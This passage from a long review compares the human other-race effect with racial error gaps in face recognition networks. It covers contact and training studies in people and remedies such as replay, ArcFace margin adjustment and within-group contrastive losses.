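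The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The adopted children in Belgium had a 3-point advantage on Caucasian faces, slightly more than the 2.3 points in the French study. With only 23 children, the true figure could plausibly range from a 1-point advantage on Asian faces to a 7-point advantage on Caucasian ones. The studies differ more clearly in how adoptees compare with local people. Adoptees in France matched them, while those in Belgium had a significantly smaller advantage on Caucasian faces than Belgian children did. The adoptees in France were adults who had lived there for 23 years on average, so longer exposure might explain the difference, but the adoptees who had been in Belgium longer showed no larger advantage.

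Neither study suggests that the first faces a person sees have a permanent effect on recognition. About half of the Belgian adoptees had spent at least their first ten months in Asia, beyond the age at which Kelly and colleagues found narrowing, yet their results matched those of children who had arrived earlier. The adoptees were barely better at recognizing Asian faces than Belgian children were. Without a comparison group raised in Asia, though, we can't tell how much early skill they had lost.

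### Contact at school and in adulthood

The adoption studies show that childhood experience matters, but not that it matters more than later experience. McKone, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *A critical period for faces*, tried to separate the two. This is impossible if people have the same amount of contact throughout their lives, so the researchers looked for groups in which it had changed. They tested 373 people at Australian universities, with an average age of 21, in four samples:

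- Asian students raised in Asia, who had moved to Australia at 17 or later
- Asian students raised in Western countries
- Caucasian students, tested on Asian faces
- students of British descent, tested on faces of more southern European appearance

Everyone took versions of the Cambridge Face Memory Test for their own group and for the other group. In the test, participants learn six faces, then see 72 sets of three faces, each containing one of the six and two strangers. The photographs vary in angle and lighting and do not show hair. McKone and colleagues subtracted each person's score for other-group faces from their score for own-group faces.

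Participants reported how much contact they had had with each group among friends, classmates and neighbours during primary school (ages 5 to 12), secondary school (12 to 18) and recent adult life. If contact in a given period mattered, the other-race effect should be smaller in people who had more other-group contact then, and larger in people who had more own-group contact.

| Period of contact | Correlations tested | In the predicted direction | Of these, significant | p for the whole pattern |
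|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5–12 | 20 | 20 | 13 | below 0.000001 |
| Ages 12–18 | 16 | 13 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Adulthood | 29 | 19 | 1 | 0.119 |

The last column accounts for overlap between the measures, since someone with many Asian friends probably also had many Asian classmates. The researchers randomly reassigned the recognition scores a million times and counted how often chance produced an equally strong pattern.

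The other-race effect disappeared in people who had enough other-race contact at primary school. Among the students raised in Asia, however, the size of the effect was unrelated to time spent in Australia, which ranged from one month to five years. At no age did contact with friends reduce the effect more than contact with neighbours. People who reported more contact after primary school also showed less prejudice, so those reports were not just noise. McKone and colleagues compare faces to languages, which children pick up by living among speakers and adults usually have to study. Adults can still improve at recognising other-race faces, but it takes thousands of training trials with feedback.

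The evidence for a window that closes at about 12 has several weaknesses. The questionnaire divided primary from secondary school at 12, so the study could not have located the change at 10 or 14. McKone and colleagues accept that some sensitivity may last into the teenage years. They also tested each period separately instead of testing whether the periods differed. Children in mixed primary schools may have lived in mixed neighbourhoods since birth, so part of the benefit could date from before age five.

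The amount and timing of contact are also hard to separate. Primary school lasts about seven years, but the students raised in Asia had lived in Australia for only 16 months on average, so they provide little evidence about the effect of several years' contact. Secondary school is a better comparison because it lasts almost as long as primary school, and contact there also had little or no measurable effect. Age therefore probably matters, although the study doesn't show how much.

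Other studies of children and teenagers give mixed support. *The development of memory for own- and other-race faces* tested 245 people in the United States, including biracial children and adults. Children aged five to seven recognised all groups of faces equally well, but from age eight the other-race effect was about as large as in adults. Biracial participants followed the same course, so early contact with two groups had not prevented the effect. This conflicts with the finding that enough contact at primary school removes it. *How is race perceived during adolescence?* (2024) pooled 16 studies of 1,321 people aged about 10 to 22 and found a small effect that did not change with age. This could be because the window had mostly closed by then. But most participants were White and lived in mainly White countries, so their contact with other groups may have changed too little to alter the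 effect at any age.

### What early and late mean for a network

In standard training, software shuffles the photographs and goes through the whole set many times, so an underrepresented group's few faces appear throughout training. Timing therefore cannot explain an error gap in a network trained in one shuffled run. It can matter when a developer first trains a network on one collection (pretraining) and then trains it further on another (fine-tuning).

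How much the late faces count depends partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each image moves the network's weights. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, which works best at 0 for faces from group A and at 1 for faces from group B. Each image moves w by a fraction s of its distance from the best value, f, for that image's group:

new w = w + s × (f − w)

The network starts with w at 0 and is trained on 9,000 faces from A and 1,000 from B. The table shows the final value of w if B's faces come first or last.

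| Learning rate, s | B first | B last |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n for the nth image | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 for the first 1,000 images, then 0.00001 | 0.58 | 0.01 |

In the first row, w is the average of everything the network has seen, so order makes no difference. With a constant learning rate, recent faces count most and B's early faces have almost no effect. With a rate that drops sharply, early faces count most and later ones have little effect, as McKone and colleagues found in people. Unlike adults, who cannot reset their own learning rate, a developer chooses the network's.

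Early training can also have lasting effects for reasons other than a falling learning rate. In 2019, Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image-recognition networks on blurred pictures before switching to sharp ones. If the blurred phase lasted too long, the networks never reached normal accuracy, however long they then trained on sharp pictures. The same blur did less harm later in training. They called the early phase a critical learning period, after the periods when poor vision does lasting damage to young animals.

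*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the same kind of sensitivity in much simpler networks, whose layers compute only weighted sums. In networks with two input pathways, like two eyes, weakening one pathway did the most damage early in training, and more damage in deeper networks. In a separate experiment, networks learned to fill in the missing entries of a table. The longer they were first trained on a different task, the more this changed how well they later generalised, and the effect also depended on depth. Long pretraining on one group's faces might therefore affect how well a network later learns another's, but these experiments did not use faces.

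The order of training can also help a network. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise objects while changing the pictures to imitate human vision from birth to age 25. Early pictures were blurred, with weak contrast and colour, and later ones gradually became clearer. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures with conflicting cues, such as an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 34% matched the shape when the network was trained in the ordinary way, and 83% did with one version of the developmental training. That version was 4.3 points less accurate. When the same levels of blur, contrast and colour came in random order, the network relied less on shape, so order itself can affect which features a network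 learns. The study did not test whether the order in which a network meets different groups of faces has a similar effect.

In 2024, Dohare and colleagues described another obstacle, called loss of plasticity. Networks that learned a long series of tasks gradually became worse at learning new ones. Periodically resetting a few little-used units kept them able to learn. A face recognition system that has been updated many times could therefore be harder to correct than a new one, for reasons unrelated to the faces it saw first.

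### Adding a second group late

The most direct test would introduce a second group's faces at different stages of training. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, whose networks trained only on White faces, proposes such an experiment but does not run it. A fair version would give every network the same Asian and White photographs and the same number of training steps, changing only when the Asian faces appeared. It would also repeat the comparison at different learning rates, because the one-weight example shows that the rate alone can reverse the result. If networks that saw Asian faces late were still worse on them at every reasonable rate, the parallel with people would be much stronger.

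In *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2019) took three networks that had already trained on at least 10 million images and fine-tuned all their layers on faces of one race. This changed which parts of the face the networks relied on, so their features had not become fixed even after very extensive training. But the change does not show that the networks made fewer errors, and Nagpal and colleagues warn that it may make a network less accurate on other faces.

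Freezing layers produces a pattern closer to the adult one. When Tian and colleagues froze VGG-Face's features and retrained only its final layer, the network still did better on White faces than on Asian ones, even though the new training data was balanced. Part of that gap may have come from the photographs, but the late training could not change features that had formed mainly on White faces. This agrees with Furl and colleagues' finding that experience has to come while features are forming.

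Frozen features can still support learning about particular people. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2021), in *Computational insights into human perceptual expertise for familiar and unfamiliar face recognition*, compared networks that had trained on faces, on objects or on nothing. They then froze each network's convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and taught the network to name new people. All the networks got better at matching photographs of those people, but only the ones with extensive face training became nearly perfect. In these networks, the improvement appeared only in the final layer, so they had learned the new people without needing better features.

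This may explain why adults can make friends of another race without getting better at recognising strangers of that race. They could learn each friend's face individually while the features they use to perceive faces stayed the same. The contact studies measured recognition of strangers, so they would miss this kind of learning. Blauch and colleagues did not compare racial groups, and it remains unknown whether frozen features learned mainly from one group support such learning equally well for another. A developer who teaches a system to recognise a few hundred employees from an underrepresented group may improve its recognition of those employees without reducing false matches among everyone else.

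### Retraining and replay

The failure of late contact in adults is therefore a poor reason to expect late data to fail in a network. Unlike a person, a network can be retrained from scratch on all the photographs in random order, which removes the problem of timing. During fine-tuning, a developer can also unfreeze every layer, raise the learning rate or bring back old photographs.

Retraining from scratch requires the developer to have kept the original photographs. *CLFace* (Hasan, Sami and Nasrabadi, 2024) describes the difficulty for systems that must keep learning new people after deployment. Storing all the past data takes a lot of space and raises privacy concerns, but training only on the new data makes the network forget people it had learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the new images change weights that the network also used to recognize the old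 faces.

Replay reduces forgetting by mixing old faces with the new ones. Abudarham and Yovel (2025), in *A developmentally inspired computational model of face recognition that learns continuously*, tested a version that does not need the original photographs. Their networks learned characters from a television series, starting with two and ending with ten, with 1,000 images of each. Each round of training used real photographs of only two people. A second network generated images of the absent people from compressed codes in memory, and the researchers added these to the training data. They repeated the experiment ten times with different people.

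Without replay, accuracy fell as the number of people grew. With replay, accuracy was also low at first because the redrawn faces were poor, but once the network had learned six people, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a network trained on everyone together. Both networks reached about 70% accuracy on pairs of strangers, which is far below ordinary face recognition systems but high for networks that had seen only ten people.

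Abudarham and Yovel suggest that their model could imitate a critical period if its features stopped changing early while it kept adding people to its memory. They leave the other-race effect to future work. Their experiment shows that replay can protect individual identities, but protecting a whole group may be harder because the replayed faces must represent the variety within it. If the network that redraws faces makes members of one group look too alike, replay could pass that error on.

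The amount of stored material matters too. In *Continual Learning of Personalized Generative Face Models with Experience Replay*, Wang, Qi and Sengupta (2024) studied networks that generate images of one person and learn from new batches of photographs over time. Replaying a random selection of old photographs worked well when the store was large, but with a small store the networks still forgot the person's earlier appearances. Choosing photographs that spanned the full range of appearances worked better. This suggests that developers could protect performance on a whole group by storing photographs of a varied selection of its members.

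The comparison with adults is most useful when a developer can make only a small correction, such as retraining the last layer or fine-tuning briefly at a low learning rate. Features learned mainly from one group's faces may then stay almost unchanged, and the error gap may remain. A stronger correction can change those features but risks lowering accuracy on the first group's faces. Nagpal and colleagues' results suggest how large that loss could be. Among small networks that they trained from scratch, one trained only on White faces accepted 79.2% of same-person pairs of White faces at a false match rate of 1%, while one trained only on Black faces accepted 28.9% of them. The White and Black training photographs came from different collections, which probably widened the difference. On a third collection, the loss was only about 22%.

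A developer who checks only the new group will not notice forgetting. In the one-weight example with a constant learning rate, w is equally far from the best values for the two groups after about 690 faces from B. More faces from B still improve the fit for B, but the fit for A is now worse than the fit for B. After all 1,000, w is 0.63 from the best value for A and 0.37 from the best value for B. If the developer replayed one face from A for every face from B, w would instead settle near 0.5. A real network has many weights and may serve both groups better than this compromise, but the developer can find out only by measuring errors on both throughout fine-tuning.

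## Learning to tell individuals apart rather than sort them into groups

Studies of contact count the faces a person has seen but record little about what the person had to do with them. A ticket inspector may see thousands of faces from another group every month and never need to tell one passenger from another. Many psychologists think that this kind of exposure does little for recognition, and that people improve through individuation, which means learning to tell members of a group apart. Sorting faces by race is easier because it requires only the features that members of a group share.

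This would help explain why contact predicts the other-race effect so weakly. It is also relevant to face recognition networks, which engineers usually train from the start to tell thousands of individuals apart.

### Training experiments with people

To separate the effect of individuation from that of exposure, researchers show people faces from two groups equally often and vary the task. *Does Repetition Always Make Perfect?* (Palma and Garcia-Marques, 2020) reviews such experiments, including the best-known one, by Tanaka and Pierce (2009). In that experiment, 23 students in Canada, most of them White, trained on African American and Hispanic faces for 45 minutes a day over five days. Half learned a separate letter for each African American face and pressed a single key for every Hispanic face. The other half did the reverse. Before and after training, everyone took a memory test with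 faces that had not appeared in the training.

Hits rose from 56% to 66% for the group of faces that participants had learned individually, and stayed at 58% for the group they had only sorted. Correct rejections of new faces rose to 68% for both. Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.42 after individuation and by 0.30 after sorting, but this difference was not statistically significant. The difference in raw accuracy gains was borderline (p = 0.058). Palma and Garcia-Marques advise caution because the difference in hits was small and correct rejections did not differ. The second test also reused the faces from the first, which may have raised both scores.

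Lebrecht, Pierce and colleagues (2009), in *Perceptual Other-Race Training Reduces Implicit Racial Bias*, ran a similar experiment with 20 White volunteers. Ten learned to tell African American faces apart, and ten saw the same faces equally often but only sorted them from Chinese faces. After five sessions, the group that learned to tell faces apart recognised faces better than the sorting group, but the test of whether it had improved more fell just short of significance (p = 0.079). The comparison after training treats the data from 20 people as 40 independent scores, so it probably overstates the evidence.

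The study's title refers to a second finding. Among the ten people who learned to tell individuals apart, those whose recognition improved more tended to show a larger drop in a measure of implicit bias. Lebrecht and colleagues call this a causal link, but training might have changed recognition and bias separately. With so few people, the true correlation could also be from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Both experiments found better recognition of the trained group, but neither tested memory for White faces, so they do not show how much the recognition gap between own-race and other-race faces narrowed.

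Sorting faces by race is so easy that people may stop looking closely, which makes it a weak control task. In 2011, McGugin and colleagues used a harder one. White participants practised telling individuals apart in one group, either African American or Hispanic, and judged the brightness of the eyes in faces from the other group. They improved more at distinguishing new faces from the group whose members they had practised telling apart. Both tasks required careful attention to every face, so neither attention nor the amount of practice readily explains the difference. In later experiments of this kind, gains were still evident two weeks after training.

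A shortened version of the training did not improve recognition in *Recognizing the Other*, a student project. Palma and Garcia-Marques describe a 1973 experiment in which Malpass and colleagues gave White participants 100 trials with feedback. The other-race effect vanished in the last 20 trials, but it had been largest in the 20 trials before that, so the improvement may have been noise.

### Years of exposure without names

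A few days in a laboratory cannot show what years of exposure might do. *Can Massive But Passive Exposure to Faces Contribute to Face Recognition Abilities?* (Yovel, Halsband and colleagues, 2012) tested the effect of long exposure in nurses on a newborn ward. These nurses see enormous numbers of babies, but hospitals strongly discourage them from using faces to tell the babies apart. The study compared 15 nurses, who had worked on the ward for 13 years on average, with 15 women of similar age in other jobs. Each woman studied a few faces at a time and then had to pick each one out of a set of six.

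The women recognised 79% of adult faces and 46% of newborn faces, and the nurses did no better on newborns than the others. This is the most direct evidence that exposure alone does little to improve recognition. However, with only 15 people in each group, the true difference between the groups could be more than half a standard deviation in either direction.

To test whether newborns look too alike for people to learn to tell them apart, Yovel and colleagues had 20 students learn the names of 12 newborns over three days. The students' recognition of newborns they had not seen in training rose from 59.4% to 71.7%. Another 28 students took the tests without training and improved from 63% to 67%, which was not significant.

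The researchers concluded that individuation had caused the improvement. The trained students gained about 8 points more than the untrained ones, but the reported test statistics imply a p-value of about 0.18, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The untrained students saw far fewer newborn faces, so comparing the two groups does not separate the effect of naming from that of exposure. Only the nurses had exposure without names, and they were 25 years older than the students. The memory test used the same photographs for study and recognition, so part of the gain may have been in remembering pictures rather than faces.

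Evidence from infants also supports this. Scott and Monesson (2010), in *Experience-dependent neural specialization during infancy*, trained infants with six monkey faces for three months. Infants trained with a different name for each monkey developed specialised brain responses to monkey faces, while those given the same amount of training without individual names did not.

### Whether sorting does harm

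In *Controlled Learning Histories with Artificial Races Induce an Other-Race–Like Recognition Effect*, Sanchez, Martin and Soto (2026) removed the influence of everyday experience by inventing "alien" races, modelled on the way facial structure varies among human groups. Some participants learned to name 25 faces from one race, others learned to say whether faces belonged to a second race, and a third group did both. The third group became better at recognising faces from the race they had learned to name and worse at recognising faces from the race they had learned to sort. In the companion experiment by McCarthy and colleagues, neither naming nor sorting had much effect on which features people relied on, which suggests that these changes in recognition do not come from using different features.

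If sorting makes recognition worse, some kinds of contact could enlarge the other-race effect. But Tanaka and Pierce's participants recognised the sorted group slightly better after training than before. This may be because they had met African American or Hispanic people outside the laboratory, whereas nobody had any earlier habits with alien faces.

Repetition is another way to increase exposure without adding new people. Across their experiments, Palma and Garcia-Marques showed own-race and other-race faces one, three or five times before a memory test. Repetition enlarged the other-race effect, although they had expected it to help most with other-race faces, which people learn poorly from a single look. This fits the idea that more exposure mainly helps people who already know what to look for. But people in a memory experiment are usually trying to remember individuals, so the result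 suggests that trying is not enough without some skill or feedback.

McKone and colleagues found that contact with friends helped no more than contact with neighbours. This seems to directly contradict the idea that individuation matters, since knowing a friend surely involves more of it than living near someone. But the difference may be too small to matter, because most children also need to tell their neighbours apart. The newborn ward is different because the nurses had no reason to learn any face.

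Age may also explain the difference. Everyday life may be enough for children to learn to tell individuals apart, while adults may need explicit practice. This would make the two sets of findings compatible, since the successful training experiments with adults all required participants to learn individual faces. A single experiment could test this by comparing naming with mere exposure in both children and adults.

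### Networks that learn people and networks that learn objects

Researchers can keep the photographs the same and change only a network's task. Dobs and colleagues (2023) and Yovel, Grosbard and Abudarham (2023) each compared networks trained to identify faces with networks trained to identify objects. The other-race effect appeared in the face-trained networks but not in the object-trained ones, according to *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features* (Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues, 2025). Dobs and colleagues also trained an object network to detect faces, with as much exposure to faces as the face-identity network had, and it still did not show the effect.

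A network trained only on objects shows little gap between groups because it recognises all faces poorly, so the small gap does not mean that object training is fairer. Training a network to identify people from one group teaches it to recognise faces, but also creates the gap. Similarly, people who learned to name individuals of one alien race gained an advantage with that race. Learning to tell individuals apart reduces a gap only if the training includes the group that is recognised less well.

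Rosemblaum and colleagues compared photographs by their raw pixels and found that two pictures of one man from different angles differed more than front-on pictures of two different men. The reverse was true in a network trained to identify more than 8,000 people, which had learned to disregard changes of angle and keep the differences between people.

To find out what this takes, the researchers trained networks on between 2 and 1,000 people, with between 1 and 300 photographs of each, and tested them on pairs of faces, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy never exceeded 75% when training included five or fewer people or only one photograph per person, no matter how large the other number was. Names alone are therefore not enough, because a network that sees only one photograph of each person cannot learn which differences between pictures to ignore.

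These networks were trained only on White faces, so the experiment cannot show whether these minimum amounts differ between groups. It does suggest that adding a single passport photograph of each of many people from an underrepresented group would be a poor substitute for learning to tell individuals in that group apart.

### The margin-based identity loss

A loss is a number that expresses how wrong a network's answer is, and training adjusts the network to make it smaller. For one photograph, the ArcFace loss is:

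loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_i) ) ]

Here θ_y is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the centre for the person it shows, and θ_i is the angle between the embedding and the centre for another person, i. The sum is over everyone else in the training set. The scale, s, sets how much small differences in angle count, and m is the margin. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the network's confidence in the right person. The loss is close to zero when the fraction is close to 1.

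Suppose a photograph's embedding lies 50 degrees from its own centre and 80 degrees from the only other centre, with s at 64. Without a margin, the loss is almost zero, so training barely moves the embedding. A margin of 0.5 radians increases the 50-degree angle to about 79 degrees in the loss calculation. The loss rises to 0.20, so training keeps pulling the embedding towards its own centre. If the other centre were 70 degrees away instead of 80, the loss with the margin would be 9.3.

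The loss already acts most strongly on people whose faces the model places close together, but it still separates people better in some groups than in others. Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained an ArcFace network on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of photographs from the web, and measured angles for people who were not in the training data. Photographs of one person lay about 35 or 36 degrees from that person's centre in every group. The nearest other person was 66 degrees away on average for Caucasian faces, 60 for Indian, 59 for African and 56 for Asian faces.

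### Asking for more separation in some groups

Because a single margin separated people better in some groups than in others, Wang and Deng gave each group its own. They fixed the margin for Caucasian faces and used a second, very small network to raise, lower or keep each of the other margins at each step of training. They trained this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when a group's angles within and between people became more like those of Caucasian faces.

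The table gives percentage accuracy on Racial Faces in the Wild and the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest. "Softmax" is an ordinary identity loss without a margin. In the adjusted version, Caucasian faces had no margin and the other groups could have one.

| Training set and loss | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Mean | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced, ArcFace | 97.4 | 95.7 | 94.6 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 2.3 |
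| Unbalanced, ArcFace with adjusted margins | 97.1 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 95.8 | 1.8 |
| Balanced, ArcFace | 96.2 | 94.7 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.6 | 1.6 |
| Balanced, ArcFace with adjusted margins | 96.3 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 1.4 |
| Balanced, softmax | 94.2 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 1.5 |
| Balanced, softmax with adjusted margins | 94.3 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.2 | 1.1 |

With ArcFace, the adjusted margins raised accuracy on Asian and African faces by about a point and barely lowered it for the other groups. The groups in the last row are almost equal, but much of that equality comes from withholding a margin that would have improved accuracy on Caucasian faces. Compared with ordinary ArcFace on the same balanced data, accuracy is 1.9 points lower on Caucasian faces and only 0.5 points higher on African faces.

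Wang and Deng also tried fixed margins that were larger for groups with fewer photographs. On the unbalanced data, this improved recognition of African faces but made recognition of Asian faces slightly worse than it was with a uniform margin. That training set had more Asian people than Indian or African people, so the rule gave Asian faces a smaller margin, but the network still had trouble telling them apart. The number of photographs is evidently a poor guide to how large a margin a group needs.

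These accuracies overstate how well the method would work in use, because studies of this kind usually choose the best threshold for each group separately, as *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* points out, whereas a deployed system normally has one. That paper, from August 2026, used a single threshold to test RamFace, a related method that also gives groups different margins. RamFace made false matches more unequal on one test and less unequal on another, and in one case the share of same-person pairs that the system accepted fell from 78.5% to 71.8%. The researchers had to rebuild RamFace from its published description, so some of these results may reflect differences in their version.

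### Comparing people within a group

The same researchers, at the University of Zurich, propose a different change, called DeSCon. ArcFace compares each photograph with people's centres, but a deployed system compares photographs with each other. DeSCon therefore adds a second loss, known as a contrastive loss, which works on pairs of photographs directly:

loss for photograph a = average over p of −log [ e^(s·cos(a, p)) / Σ e^(s·cos(a, x)) ]

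Here p is another photograph of the same person, and cos(a, p) is the similarity of the two embeddings. The sum runs over all the photographs x in the comparison, which include those of the same person and a selection of strangers. With s at 64, a stranger with a similarity of 0.5 counts about 600 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.4, so the loss acts almost entirely on the closest lookalikes, who are also the people a system is most likely to confuse with that person.

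The versions of DeSCon differ in which strangers they include. One uses everyone in the current batch of photographs, another uses only people from the same demographic group, and DeSCon-Hard uses only the ten most similar people from that group. DeSCon-Hard is close to the human training because the network has to tell apart people it can't distinguish by race.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all groups have the same error rate and 1 if all the errors fall on one group. The table shows their results on Racial Faces in the Wild after balanced training, with one threshold for all groups.

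| Network | Method | Same-person pairs accepted | Inequality of false matches | Inequality of false non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers | ArcFace | 74.1% | 0.64 | 0.135 |
| 50 layers | RamFace | 73.1% | 0.82 | 0.115 |
| 50 layers | DeSCon-Hard | 74.7% | 0.58 | 0.119 |
| 100 layers | ArcFace | 75.4% | 0.88 | 0.157 |
| 100 layers | RamFace | 78.0% | 0.94 | 0.160 |
| 100 layers | DeSCon-Hard | 75.8% | 0.64 | 0.133 |

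DeSCon-Hard reduced both kinds of inequality in both networks and slightly raised the share of same-person pairs accepted. The improvement in false matches is much less certain than it looks. The false-match scores on this test all differ by about 0.06 or a multiple of that, which is the spacing the formula produces if there were only 11 false matches across the four groups. In that case, the fall from 0.64 to 0.58 would mean that one false match had moved from one group to another.

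The figures for false non-matches are more reliable because the networks missed roughly 3,000 same-person pairs, about a quarter of the total. The improvement in false non-matches was modest, about 12% for the smaller network and 15% for the larger one. DeSCon-Hard also reduced both kinds of inequality on two other photo collections, which makes the benefit more likely to be real.

MixFairFace, which blends the features of different people during training and needs no group labels, reduced the inequality of false non-matches further, from 0.135 to 0.086 in the smaller network. It also accepted slightly more same-person pairs on this test. On IJB-C, a larger and more varied benchmark, it accepted only 73.4% of same-person pairs at a strict threshold, compared with 90.9% for ArcFace. A method can therefore look fair and accurate on one set of photographs and perform badly on another.

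### Removing race from the embedding

Some developers try to remove information about race altogether, rather than improve separation within groups. In adversarial training, the developer trains a second network to predict a person's race from the embedding, and trains the main network to make those predictions fail. They reason that a system cannot be racially biased if its embeddings contain no information about race. According to the Zurich researchers, such systems often become less accurate overall because demographic information is very useful for recognition.

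The reasoning also has a flaw. Suppose the embeddings of two groups form separate clusters, and the network removes the difference by shifting one cluster on top of the other. The groups no longer differ in average position, but the distances between members of the same group are unchanged, and so is the number of false matches within each group. The shift also brings members of different groups closer together, which can cause false matches between them.

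Real adversarial training can change embeddings in more complicated ways, so it may sometimes help. But it does not directly teach a network to tell apart members of a group on which it performs poorly. Telling people to ignore race has the same limitation, since it does not show them which other features to use.

### Changing the network's design

A network's depth can also affect how evenly it performs across groups. In the Zurich results, going from 50 layers to 100 with ordinary ArcFace raised the share of same-person pairs accepted from 74.1% to 75.4%, but it also raised the inequality of false non-matches from 0.135 to 0.157. Under the older measure, which uses a separate threshold for each group, the larger network looked fairer.

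In 2023, Dooley and colleagues used a program to search many combinations of network design and training settings for those that did well on both accuracy and fairness. The best designs it found outperformed standard networks on both. This remedy has no close human counterpart, because nobody can change the structure of an observer's visual system. It is also harder to interpret than a change of objective, because researchers can't tell from a successful design alone why it performs more evenly across groups.

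### Whether individuation training carries over

Individuation training gives people practice they may not have had in everyday life. A face recognition network is already trained to identify every person in its training set, whatever their group, so by this reasoning individuation training should do little for it.

The experiments with balanced data partly support this. Wang and Deng's ArcFace network, trained on equal numbers of people from each group with the same objective for everyone, still made 1.6 times as many errors on Asian faces as on Caucasian ones, so a lack of practice at telling individuals apart is probably not the whole problem. Larger margins and harder comparisons reduced the gap but did not close it.

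The argument is weaker for unbalanced data, because the same objective can require different distinctions for different groups. Suppose a training set has 9,000 people from group A and 100 from group B. For a photograph of someone from B, the loss includes 9,099 other people, 99% of them from A. The network can rule out nearly all of them using features that members of B share. Only 99 comparisons require it to tell members of B apart, while a photograph of someone from A involves 8,999 within-group comparisons. Although each person in B has their own label, the network's task for them is closer to sorting by race.

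If this matters in practice, comparing people within groups should help most when the training data are unbalanced. The Zurich team also trained networks on an unbalanced collection and tested them on Racial Faces in the Wild. DeSCon-Hard lowered the inequality of false matches from 0.64 to 0.46 but hardly changed the inequality of false non-matches (0.064 to 0.063). By the same calculation as before, a single false match moving between groups could account for the first change. Both measures improved somewhat on the team's second test. The explanation is plausible, but this evidence is too slight to confirm it.

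Individuation training may help more with models that were never trained to identify people. Many image models learn from short labels or web captions. A caption such as "a woman at a market in Lagos" describes a place and a kind of person, and a model can learn to match it to the picture without distinguishing that woman from anyone else. Other captions name people, most of them famous. If the famous people come mainly from some groups, the model could learn individuals in those groups and only categories in the rest. That would resemble the human other-race effect more closely than anything in a standard face recognition network.

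The object-trained networks give some reason to expect identity training to help here, since they did not acquire the skill from seeing faces alone. A direct test would further train two copies of a caption-trained model on the same photographs of an underrepresented group. One copy would learn the people's names, and the other would learn only descriptions of the pictures. If the first copy became much better at matching new people from that group, the human remedy would have carried over to the model. Neither 2023 comparison tested this, because both were designed to explain how the gap arises, not how to repair it.

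A developer would also have to decide whether to make the repair at all. Training a captioning system to tell individuals apart gives it some of the abilities of a face recognition system, along with the privacy risks. If the system is only meant to describe scenes, describing people from the underrepresented group more accurately may be more useful than naming individuals.

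## Motivation and group membership in human observers

Social accounts of the other-race effect hold that people often have the skill to recognize faces of another race but don't use it, because they see the person mainly as a member of a group. If so, a simple instruction could shrink the effect within minutes, without the practice that individuation training provides. Face recognition networks have no obvious equivalent of such a change in attitude, so the more of the human effect these accounts explain, the less that effect has in common with network errors.

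### Race as a distracting feature

Levin argued in 2000 that people register race as a feature in its own right, but only in faces of other groups. Attention given to race is not available for the details that identify the person. In *Of kith and kin*, Correll, Hudson and colleagues give the example of nose length, which differs between Black and White faces on average but varies much less among Black faces. A White observer who attends to it therefore learns the face's group but little about whose face it is.

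Levin's participants, most of them White, searched arrays of two, four or eight faces for one Black face among White ones, or one White face among Black ones. The lone Black face stood out more than the lone White one, especially to participants who had the most trouble recognising Black faces. Levin then made Black faces that differed from one another in the features that usually mark race. Participants who had done badly with ordinary Black faces did better with these, which is consistent with their having looked at the wrong features before.

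This would be striking evidence, but Correll and colleagues note that Walker and Tanaka failed to replicate it in 2003. In *Visual search for own- and other-race faces within and across race distractors*, 48 Chinese and 48 Caucasian participants searched well-controlled grey-scale photographs. Other-race faces did not pop out for either group.

Levin's account resembles the earlier example of a learner that relied on the wrong one of two features. But that learner had lost the other feature altogether, while Levin's observers could still use it if they looked for it.

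### Adding motivation to experience

Hugenberg, Young and colleagues combined the social and perceptual explanations in *The Categorization-Individuation Model* (2010). On their account, observers look closely at a face only if they have some reason to tell that person from others. Telling people apart also takes skill, which comes from experience. If either the reason or the skill is missing, observers take in little more than the person's group.

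Suppose recognition equals the lower of skill and motivation. In an invented example, an observer has 8 of each for own-race faces, but a skill of 5 and a motivation of 4 for other-race faces. Recognition is then 8 for own-race faces and 4 for other-race faces. Raising motivation for other-race faces to 8 improves recognition only to 5, because skill now limits it. Lowering motivation for own-race faces to 4 reduces recognition of them from 8 to 4. For someone with long experience of both groups, and so a skill of 8 for each, the same increase in motivation for other-race faces would raise recognition from 4 to 8.

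### Labels on same-race faces

In *The Cross-Category Effect* (2007), Bernstein, Young and Hugenberg lowered participants' motivation to recognise familiar kinds of faces. In the first study, they labelled the people in the photographs as students at the participants' own university or at another one. In the second, the experimenters made up the groups. In both studies, participants were better at recognising supposed members of their own group.

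Experiments on group membership usually show White participants only White faces, with a coloured background to indicate each face's group. Because the researchers assign the groups at random, neither experience nor a difference in the faces can explain why participants remember their own group better. Memory also seems to depend on which faces participants expect to need. *Group Information Enhances Recognition of Both Learned and Unlearned Face Appearances* (Trzewik, Goshen-Gottstein and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which some participants played soldiers and others played spies who would infiltrate the other group. The soldiers remembered their own group better, while the spies remembered both groups equally well.

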